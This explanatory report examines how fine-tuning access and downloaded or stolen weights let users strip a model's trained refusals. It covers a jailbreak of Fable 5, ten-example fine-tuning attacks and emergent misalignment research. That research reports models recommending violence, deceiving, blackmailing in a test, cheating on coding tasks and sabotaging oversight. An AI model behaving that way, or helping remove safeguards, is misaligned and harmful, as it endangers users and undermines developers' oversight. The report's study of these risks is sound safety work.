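# How fine-tuning access and released or leaked model weights give users a developer's control over AI systems

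## What an AI developer controls that an ordinary user does not

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large mathematical function that computes a response from text, images or other data. The response depends on the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. The company or research group that produces the weights is the model's developer. Most people who use AI never work with the weights directly. They type into a chat window, and a computer in a data centre runs the model and sends back an answer.

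Some users gain part of the control that a developer has over its model. A business can pay a developer to train a model on the business's own data. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter. People have also stolen weights or shared them without the developer's permission.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study for a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology, Brammer (2023) compares a model's weights to knobs, an image borrowed from the technology writer George Lawton. The knobs control an enormous number of simple calculations that turn an input into an output. To train the model, engineers give it an input, measure how far its output is from the one they want, and use the difference to adjust the knobs. They repeat this many times. The largest version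 of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of text. It picks up grammar, facts and programming, including some knowledge that its developer would prefer to keep out of its answers. The pre-trained model is capable but awkward to use. It may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer, because text often lists several questions in a row.

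Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset or task to change how it behaves. Like pre-training, it adjusts the model's weights, but it starts from the values pre-training produced, so it costs far less. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests. Fine-tuning is one of several "post-training" techniques. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from these techniques.

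The refusals that a developer trains into a model's weights are model-level safeguards. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans around a model that the developer hosts on its own or a partner's servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both kinds. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the defences on Claude Fable 5 include training the model to decline dangerous requests and using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during a conversation and block the ones that look harmful. The company also reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

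Copying a model's weights to another machine separates the safeguards trained into the model from those the developer runs around it. The copy keeps the trained refusals but runs without the developer's classifiers, logs and account bans.

### Why a prompt steers a model without changing it

The computer runs a user's prompt through the model's weights and produces a response piece by piece. The weights stay fixed throughout, much as a calculator's wiring does when someone types in a sum.

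A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building a product on the model, places before the user's conversation. It might give the assistant a name or limit it to questions about train tickets. The model processes these instructions together with the user's messages, so they can change its answers a lot. But they don't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, so its earlier behaviour returns when they are removed. Chat products that seem to remember a user can also work without changing the weights, by saving notes and adding them to the model's input as text.

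Users can also jailbreak a model, which means wording requests so that it does something its safeguards should have stopped. But the jailbreak has to be included in each new conversation, and on a hosted model the developer can notice those conversations and respond. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behaviour carries over to every later conversation with that version of the model, without special wording.

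### The developer's six powers

A developer chooses what its model learns, starting with which data to use for pre-training and what to filter out. It decides how the model answers, whose instructions take priority, and what the model works towards when it carries out a long task alone. It also adds or removes safeguards, which involves trade-offs. Anthropic, for example, set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as a "safety margin", knowing that this would annoy people.

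Once the model is in use, the developer decides who gets access and on what terms. It can monitor how people use the model, within any privacy terms it has agreed to, and it can correct the model or withdraw it.

A chat user has almost none of a developer's control over a model. A weight holder, meaning anyone with a full copy of the model's weights, whether downloaded legitimately or stolen, has most of that control, at least over that copy. Customers of a fine-tuning API, a service that lets them train a company's model on their own data without receiving its weights, have an amount of control between the two.

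| Power | Chat user | Fine-tuning customer | Weight holder | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the model learns | None | Can add training data, subject to the provider's checks | Can add any training data, but inherits the original pre-training | Full, from pre-training onwards |
| Setting its behaviour and aims | Only through prompts | Lasting changes to the customer's own version, within the provider's limits | Lasting changes to the holder's own copy | Full, for every user of the hosted model |
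| Adding or removing safeguards | None | Can affect model-level safeguards; the provider keeps the system-level ones | Can alter model-level safeguards, and decides whether to have any system-level ones | Full, on the hosted model |
| Deciding who gets access | None | Over its own product, under the provider's terms | Over its own copy, including whether to pass it on | Full on the hosted model; none over copies in other hands |
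| Watching its use | None | Over its own product; the provider can watch too | Over its own copy; the developer sees nothing | Full on the hosted model; none over copies in other hands |
| Correcting or withdrawing it | None | Over its own version; the provider can also shut it down | Over its own copy | Full on the hosted model; none over copies in other hands |

Someone who downloads a model's weights still lacks some of the developer's control. They can't choose the pre-training data, but they get the result of that training without paying for it, which for many purposes is better than having the choice. They are also limited by their hardware. Brammer points out that the largest models need more computing power than an ordinary household has, though developers also release smaller ones that are still powerful. Finally, a weight holder's changes affect only the copy they modify, while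 a developer who changes a hosted model changes it for everyone who uses it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic uses several of these powers with its most capable public models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 9, 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the accompanying technical report, attributes the whole difference between the models to Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. A member of the public and an approved security firm can therefore put the same question to the same underlying model and get different treatment, and Anthropic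 decides which treatment each receives.

That description suggests that much of the difference lies outside the weights, in the classifiers and the access rules. Some of it may be in the weights, since Anthropic's defences for the earlier Fable 5 also included trained refusals. To the extent that the difference lies outside the weights, a thief who took them would get something closer to Mythos than to Fable.

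Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, restricting Mythos to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the shutdown the same day.

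A jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5 prompted the order. It led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious this was because, in its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

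In August, however, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work that could be used for harm as well as good, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

In about two months, Anthropic withdrew a model, tightened its safeguards, restored it and loosened other safeguards. It also required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable so that it could study jailbreaks and respond to them, a policy it admits "carries real costs for us with customers". Its control was still imperfect. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it shut the model down in June because a government ordered it to. But the order could work only because Anthropic still controlled access to the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on June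 9, switching off its own servers on June 12 would not have affected the copies already on other people's machines.

### Access as a gradient

Two categories, "open" and "closed", are too few to describe access to AI models, as the fine-tuning customer shows. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes six levels instead. The first is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. The second is gradual or staged release, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks. The third is hosted access through a simple interface such as a chat window, and the fourth is access through an API, which lets other software use the model. The fifth is a downloadable model, and the sixth is a fully open system, whose components are all public, including the training data.

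Solaiman argues that each step toward openness involves a tradeoff. More openness lets outsiders audit and study a system, and it keeps power from concentrating in a few large companies. But it also makes misuse harder to trace and lets users disable safety controls more easily. The developer of a hosted model can still limit how heavily someone uses it or revoke their access.

Brammer and a working group of experts built on this gradient to define seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. The study adds a level for models that the developer has only described in a published paper, and it separates downloads that require an application from downloads open to anyone. It also rates several risks at each level. The rating for malicious use is low where outsiders have nothing or only a paper, low-medium for an API that only answers queries, medium for an API that gives researchers a deeper view of the model,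 medium-high for downloadable models, and high for fully open ones. The reasoning is that altering a model takes much less money and skill once someone has its components. The developer also cannot take back a fully open release.

These ratings are useful as a ranking, but they are partly expert judgement, as Brammer acknowledges. The matrix also leaves out the benefits of openness, which the study discusses separately.

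Neither gradient has a clear place for a user who can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. The deeper of Brammer's two API levels assumes controls that stop users from modifying the model, and Solaiman mentions that a developer can add fine-tuning to an API but gives it no level of its own. The gap between downloadable and fully open matters less here than it does in the ratings, since a person with the full weights can run and alter a model whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. Both gradients mainly describe what developers choose to release, but a thief with the weights has the same technical control as someone who downloaded them with permission.

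Controlling a model is also different from being able to do great harm with it. Brammer observes that leading AI companies generally have more resources and technical expertise than users do, even when the users are malicious groups. This is a reason not to treat companies and users as equals. But much of what a company spends goes into producing the weights, and a person who already has them does not have to repeat that spending.

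The claim to test is that users who gain these powers, through fine-tuning access or a copy of the weights, pose a misuse risk comparable to the developer's. That requires them to be able to do about as much harm with the model as the developer could, and to be about as likely to do it.

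## How fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and goals

Fine-tuning gives a user real but imprecise control over how a model behaves. The user chooses the training data or the scoring rule, but has little control over which weights change or what else about the model changes as a result.

### One training step

Suppose a hotel fine-tunes a model to answer guests' questions. One training example pairs a question about checkout with the answer "Checkout is at eleven". The computer runs the question and the first three words of the answer through the model, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model might give "noon" a probability of 30% and "eleven" only 5%.

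The training program then measures the error, or loss. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a probability of 5% the loss is about 3.0, and for 100% it would be zero. Next, the program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose very slightly. This rate of change is the weight's gradient. Finally, the program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

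new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After this update the model might give "eleven" a probability of 6%, which lowers the loss to about 2.8. In practice the program averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each update and works through the whole dataset this way.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the whole process as one formula. Fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

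sum over all examples of −log p(answer | system prompt, question; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights and p for the probability that the changed model assigns to the desired answer. The formula is the same whether the answers are about checkout times or fraud. It has no term that rewards the model for keeping its old behaviour, so any behaviour that the examples don't cover, including refusing dangerous requests, can weaken as a side effect.

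### Answers, preferences and scores

The hotel's method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the answers the model should learn to give. In preference fine-tuning, the customer supplies two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Preference fine-tuning suits qualities such as tone, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

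Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need example answers. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, explains that the model produces several answers to each prompt, and a "grader" defined by the customer scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model reaches the right verdict, and the other half on how well a second model rates its explanation.

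The grading rule acts as the training objective, because it is the algorithm's only information about what the customer wants. If the rule gives persuasive answers more points than accurate ones, training will favour persuasion. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a user's review of the service, customers have been able to write their own programs to compute the score.

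Reinforcement fine-tuning can only strengthen what a model can already do at least occasionally, which limits how it can be misused. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through this method, because it never produces a successful answer to reinforce. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down, but anyone who has a model's weights can run the same kind of training without it.

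### Changing 0.39% of a matrix

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. A language model holds most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation freezes each original matrix, W, and trains a correction made by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A:

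adapted matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a "rank" of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries to train, or 0.39% of the number in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same dimensions as its example. The product of B and A is the same size as W, so the correction can change every entry of W, but it has to be a combination of eight simple patterns. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

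Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file recording the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. People who have the original weights can therefore share a modification without sending the whole model.

Restricting the update in this way reduces performance less than one might expect. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, reports in its *LoRA Primer* that the method matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices, so two fine-tuned models with the same score on a task may still differ in other ways.

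### $8.75 million against $6

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed for training as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the gradients. The comparison below applies the rule to an imaginary model with 70 billion weights. It assumes that each GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

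| | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^18 |
| GPU-hours | About 4.4 million | About 2.9 |
| Cost | About $8.75 million | About $6 |

The model is the same size in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the amount of data. Low-rank adaptation skips the gradients for the frozen weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the method's computing needs at about 67% of those of full fine-tuning, which would lower the smaller figure from $6 to about $4.

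The $8.75 million total excludes the developer's spending on staff, data, experiments and failed runs, so the actual cost is far higher. The user's total excludes preparing a dataset and the several attempts the user will probably need. A 70-billion-weight model is also too large for the memory of most single GPUs, so the user would have to rent several for a shorter time. Even if these complications made fine-tuning a hundred times more expensive, it would cost $600.

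The $6 of fine-tuning changes only how an existing model uses its abilities, so a user can't turn a weak model into a leading one at that price. The low cost matters most when the model already has a dangerous ability and only its training to refuse prevents people from using it.

### Ten examples against a model's refusals

Qi and colleagues tested that situation in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through the company's API, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The main measure was the "harmfulness rate", the share of replies that received a 5.

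Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general, not just the ones they were trained on. OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop the experiment, and the researchers told the company about the results before publishing them.

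They also fine-tuned both models on ordinary datasets of instructions and helpful answers, as a well-meaning business might. This did less damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one dataset and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from below 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, respectively. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training while learning something else, or that training for helpfulness may have worked against their tendency to refuse.

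Both models are now long out of date, and providers have had three years to respond to these results. The tests also measured the models' willingness to answer rather than how useful the answers would be to a criminal. But the results do show that the harmful content came from knowledge already in the weights, because ten examples are far too few to teach a model about 11 areas of prohibited activity.

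### The first words of a refusal

Ten examples can be enough to remove a behaviour that a company used many thousands of examples to train. In 2024, Qi and another group of colleagues offered an explanation, which they called "shallow safety alignment". Each token that a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with "I can't help" will almost certainly continue as a refusal. Safety training can therefore teach a model to refuse mainly by making such openings more likely, while hardly changing what the model would write after a different opening.

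*ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI peer review, summarises the 2024 paper's evidence for this. Token-by-token comparisons of models' predictions showed that safety training had most of its effect at the start of the reply. If so, a few fine-tuning examples need only change the opening words, and the model will produce the rest of the harmful answer from what it learned in pre-training.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which a model received 100 harmful instructions with the start of a harmful reply already written. The model continued the reply more often when the prewritten part was longer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to the way models learn from text in sequence, which concentrates the gradients from safety training on the early tokens.

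Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) refined this hypothesis in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They agree that safety training mostly reshapes the first few tokens, but they found that a short harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful. The weakness therefore extends beyond the opening words, because models tend to continue in whatever direction the text is already going.

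The shallow pattern may also be avoidable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a model without it, although *Rethinking Deep Alignment* calls it inevitable under current training. The *ShallowDefend* model writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision, and the effects of its safety training are spread across the assessment and peak around the decision. This should help against attacks that tamper with the start of a reply. Whether it would help against fine-tuning is less clear, since a person who can train the model can also train it to reach a different decision.

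The 2024 paper tested two remedies on small Llama and Gemma models. One added training examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then recovers. The other penalised changes to the first few tokens of a reply during later fine-tuning. Both made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all, and the penalty works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

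Experiments since 2025 suggest that fine-tuning can change more than a model's refusals, including how the model acts in areas that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

Early that year, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly or arguing that humans should be eradicated. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". A version trained on secure code did not show it, so the cause was the content of the answers and not fine-tuning itself.

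The effect's frequency depended on the questions asked. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers picked for bringing out interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) then showed that code was not essential. The team trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the misalignment involves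 more than the loss of refusals.

The same team got a similar result with reinforcement learning, using graders that rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving inaccurate answers in a narrow field. The model became broadly misaligned even though a score carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had some internal representation of bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen.

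### Which models are susceptible

Later work has found large differences between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained separate versions of 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code. The insecure code made only two of the 12 significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three more in one of the runs. In one stark example of the effect, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described a confrontation with a gun.

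The only models in the group with more than 200 billion weights were the two that were consistently affected and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without instruction training, which was affected in one run. Misalignment also tended to appear late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A business that fine-tunes carefully can therefore often avoid the problem.

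In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Their score is the increase in a model's rate of bad behaviour after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

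| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

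As a control for 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, and those versions hardly shifted. The ranking of the models is tentative, partly because each had only one training run per dataset. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since a model that has become worse at answering can look more misaligned. Qwen3.8-27B barely moved, perhaps because low-rank adaptation reached fewer parts of its unusual design, in which case the result wouldn't show that the model is more resistant.

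Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between susceptibility and size, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. But their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they could not test what happens above 200 billion. The two studies agree about insecure code. In the later comparison, models trained on it gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, although they did shift on discrimination. Other data affected models of this size much more. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

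### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened several features linked to unpleasant characters, and one "toxic persona" feature had the most influence. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The written reasoning of some of the reasoning models also included references to a "bad boy persona".

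Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training dataset for the text that activated these features most, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned about bad characters during pre-training, and narrow fine-tuning makes it behave like one of them.

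Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern did not appear when they prompted a model to act evil. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for instance from advice to code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

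Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that behaved best at the start worsened the most. They see this as a sign that fine-tuning wears away earlier training more than it creates something new.

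These explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles make them sound. A persona feature could help cause the harmful answers, with a strength that depends on how closely each prompt resembles the training data. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a complete change of character, but they don't show that persona features have no effect. No experiment has yet tested all the explanations on the same models and data, as Domingues and colleagues note, so it is too early to choose between them.

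Researchers also disagree about how durable the change is. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that good behaviour seemed to return almost at once, but this depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad training answers. When the lengths were evened out, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly, so whoever fine-tunes a model next can apparently change its behaviour again.

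### How precisely a user can aim the change

Emergent misalignment is a side effect, so it is evidence of the limits of a user's control as well as its reach. Developers face the same limits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes attempts at Google DeepMind to keep unwanted traits out of a model by filtering its fine-tuning data. Traits such as confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, still carried over from the model that had written the training answers. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in small models that examples that are nearly harmless in one dataset can be harmful when the data around them changes.

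A developer may be able to limit how far the effects of later fine-tuning spread. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model that OpenAI rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution in realistic conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned this model, and an earlier version without the reinforcement training, to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, where higher scores are better, the earlier version lost 0.36 points and the rewarded model lost 0.08.

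The narrow training still worked on both versions, so someone who wanted a model that gives bad medical advice could have made one from either. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the earlier version lost 0.35 points and the specially trained one lost 0.31. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of the beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general, because the earlier version had received neither.

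### Whether a fine-tuned model has new goals

People often say that fine-tuning can change a model's goals, but "goal" can be defined loosely or strictly. A model could have a goal in the sense that its behaviour tends towards some outcome across many situations. A stricter definition would require the model to represent that outcome internally, plan towards it, and try another route if the first is blocked.

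The experiments clearly show stable tendencies but offer much less evidence of planning, because most of them test only a model's answer to a single question. A model that writes about ruling the world has not taken any steps towards doing so. In Wang and colleagues' work, the closest evidence of planning comes from models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned.

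Different kinds of misconduct in a model rise and fall together only loosely. This fits a set of loosely related tendencies better than a single new goal, which should make them all rise and fall together. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models in which both models had the same score on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a range of OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between different tests of alignment, although this was more than chance would produce.

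A grading rule does not automatically become the model's goal, even though the model is trained to score well on it. Suppose a hotel rewards its assistant for high ratings from guests. The assistant could learn to solve their problems or to flatter them, and if both earn the same ratings in training, the algorithm won't favour either. The difference would show up later, when a guest needs to hear something unwelcome.

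A stable tendency to follow instructions may be all that a person needs to misuse a model. Someone who wants to run a fraud can supply that aim in a prompt, and the model can carry out the instructions without valuing fraud itself. Fine-tuning makes the model comply reliably, and with reinforcement learning it can also make the model better at whatever the person chooses to score.

A broader change of character could even hinder the model's user. A model that has become generally deceptive may deceive them, and one trained on bad advice may give them bad advice too. Fine-tuning also made every model in Domingues and colleagues' comparison less coherent on average. The drop was very slight for two models, but Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points. Cheap fine-tuning is enough to make a model stop refusing, but making it both compliant and dependable takes more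 skill and testing.

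## Fine-tuning through a company's API

A hotel that trains a model through a fine-tuning API uploads a file of questions and answers and pays a fee. The provider trains the model on its own computers and gives the hotel the new model's name, which the hotel's software uses to send it questions. The provider is usually the model's developer, although Microsoft, for example, also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. Because every step happens on its machines, the provider can check the data before training, test the new model before anyone uses it, and switch it off later.

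### One job, from account to retirement

Customer and provider each control part of every stage.

| Stage | What the customer decides | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Whether to apply, and in whose name | The choice of who may train which models |
| Data upload | The examples, or the grading rule | The usage policy and the minimum size |
| Screening | How to revise a rejected dataset | The definition of harmful content, and how much is too much |
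| Training | The base model, the method and some settings | The weights, the hardware and the list of models on offer |
| Testing | Its own tests of quality | The safety tests and the pass mark |
| Hosting | Which product to use the model in | The only copy, and the date when it stops working |
| Monitoring | How to supervise its own users | Filters, logs (within its privacy terms) and the power to close the account |

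OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten, so the minimum does not prevent this. Customers can also fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, building up changes over several jobs. OpenAI saves a version of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, in case the final version has memorised the examples instead of learning from them.

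Fine-tuning can improve a model's abilities as well as its style. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), training GPT-4o on expert demonstrations led to a then-record score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software.

### How close an API brings a closed model to an open one

In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and five colleagues argued that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model's risk closer to an open model's. OpenAI had argued that its models were not high-risk as long as it excluded dangerous uses, assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues replied that fine-tuning is "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails trained into a model, and that removing them was as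 easy and cheap on a closed model as on an open one. They therefore thought policymakers should worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it.

The part of the argument about refusals has held up well. A year later, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, showed that fine-tuning could remove almost all refusals from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers train, despite the companies' moderation systems.

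But when a hosted model loses its refusals, the provider can still filter and log its use or shut it down, which it can't do with a downloaded copy. Qi and colleagues attacked both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, but Meta can't shut down the copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers.

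A provider's ability to close accounts helps most against misuse that needs the model for a long time. Someone running a large fraud may send the model thousands of requests, which gives the provider many chances to notice and interrupt the operation. But someone who needs a single dangerous answer may have it before anyone looks at the logs.

The provider also has to use its power to filter and monitor its models. Murphy and colleagues judged that even a simple filter on the models' replies would have protected the three closed models against their attacks, and complained that developers "barely seem to be even trying". They added that no known method could guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. In early 2025, closed models with fine-tuning were closer in risk to open ones than they needed to be. One of the brief's key takeaways, that APIs can "bridge the risk difference" between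 the two, is too strong for a provider that actively filters and monitors its models.

### Checking the data and the finished model

Researchers are trying to make refusals survive further training, but for now providers depend on checks around the training. The first check runs classifiers over the customer's dataset and rejects it if they flag too much. In Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4o generation, the classifiers screen for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If they find content above a set level of severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible. The customer pays nothing for the failed job and can't change the thresholds.

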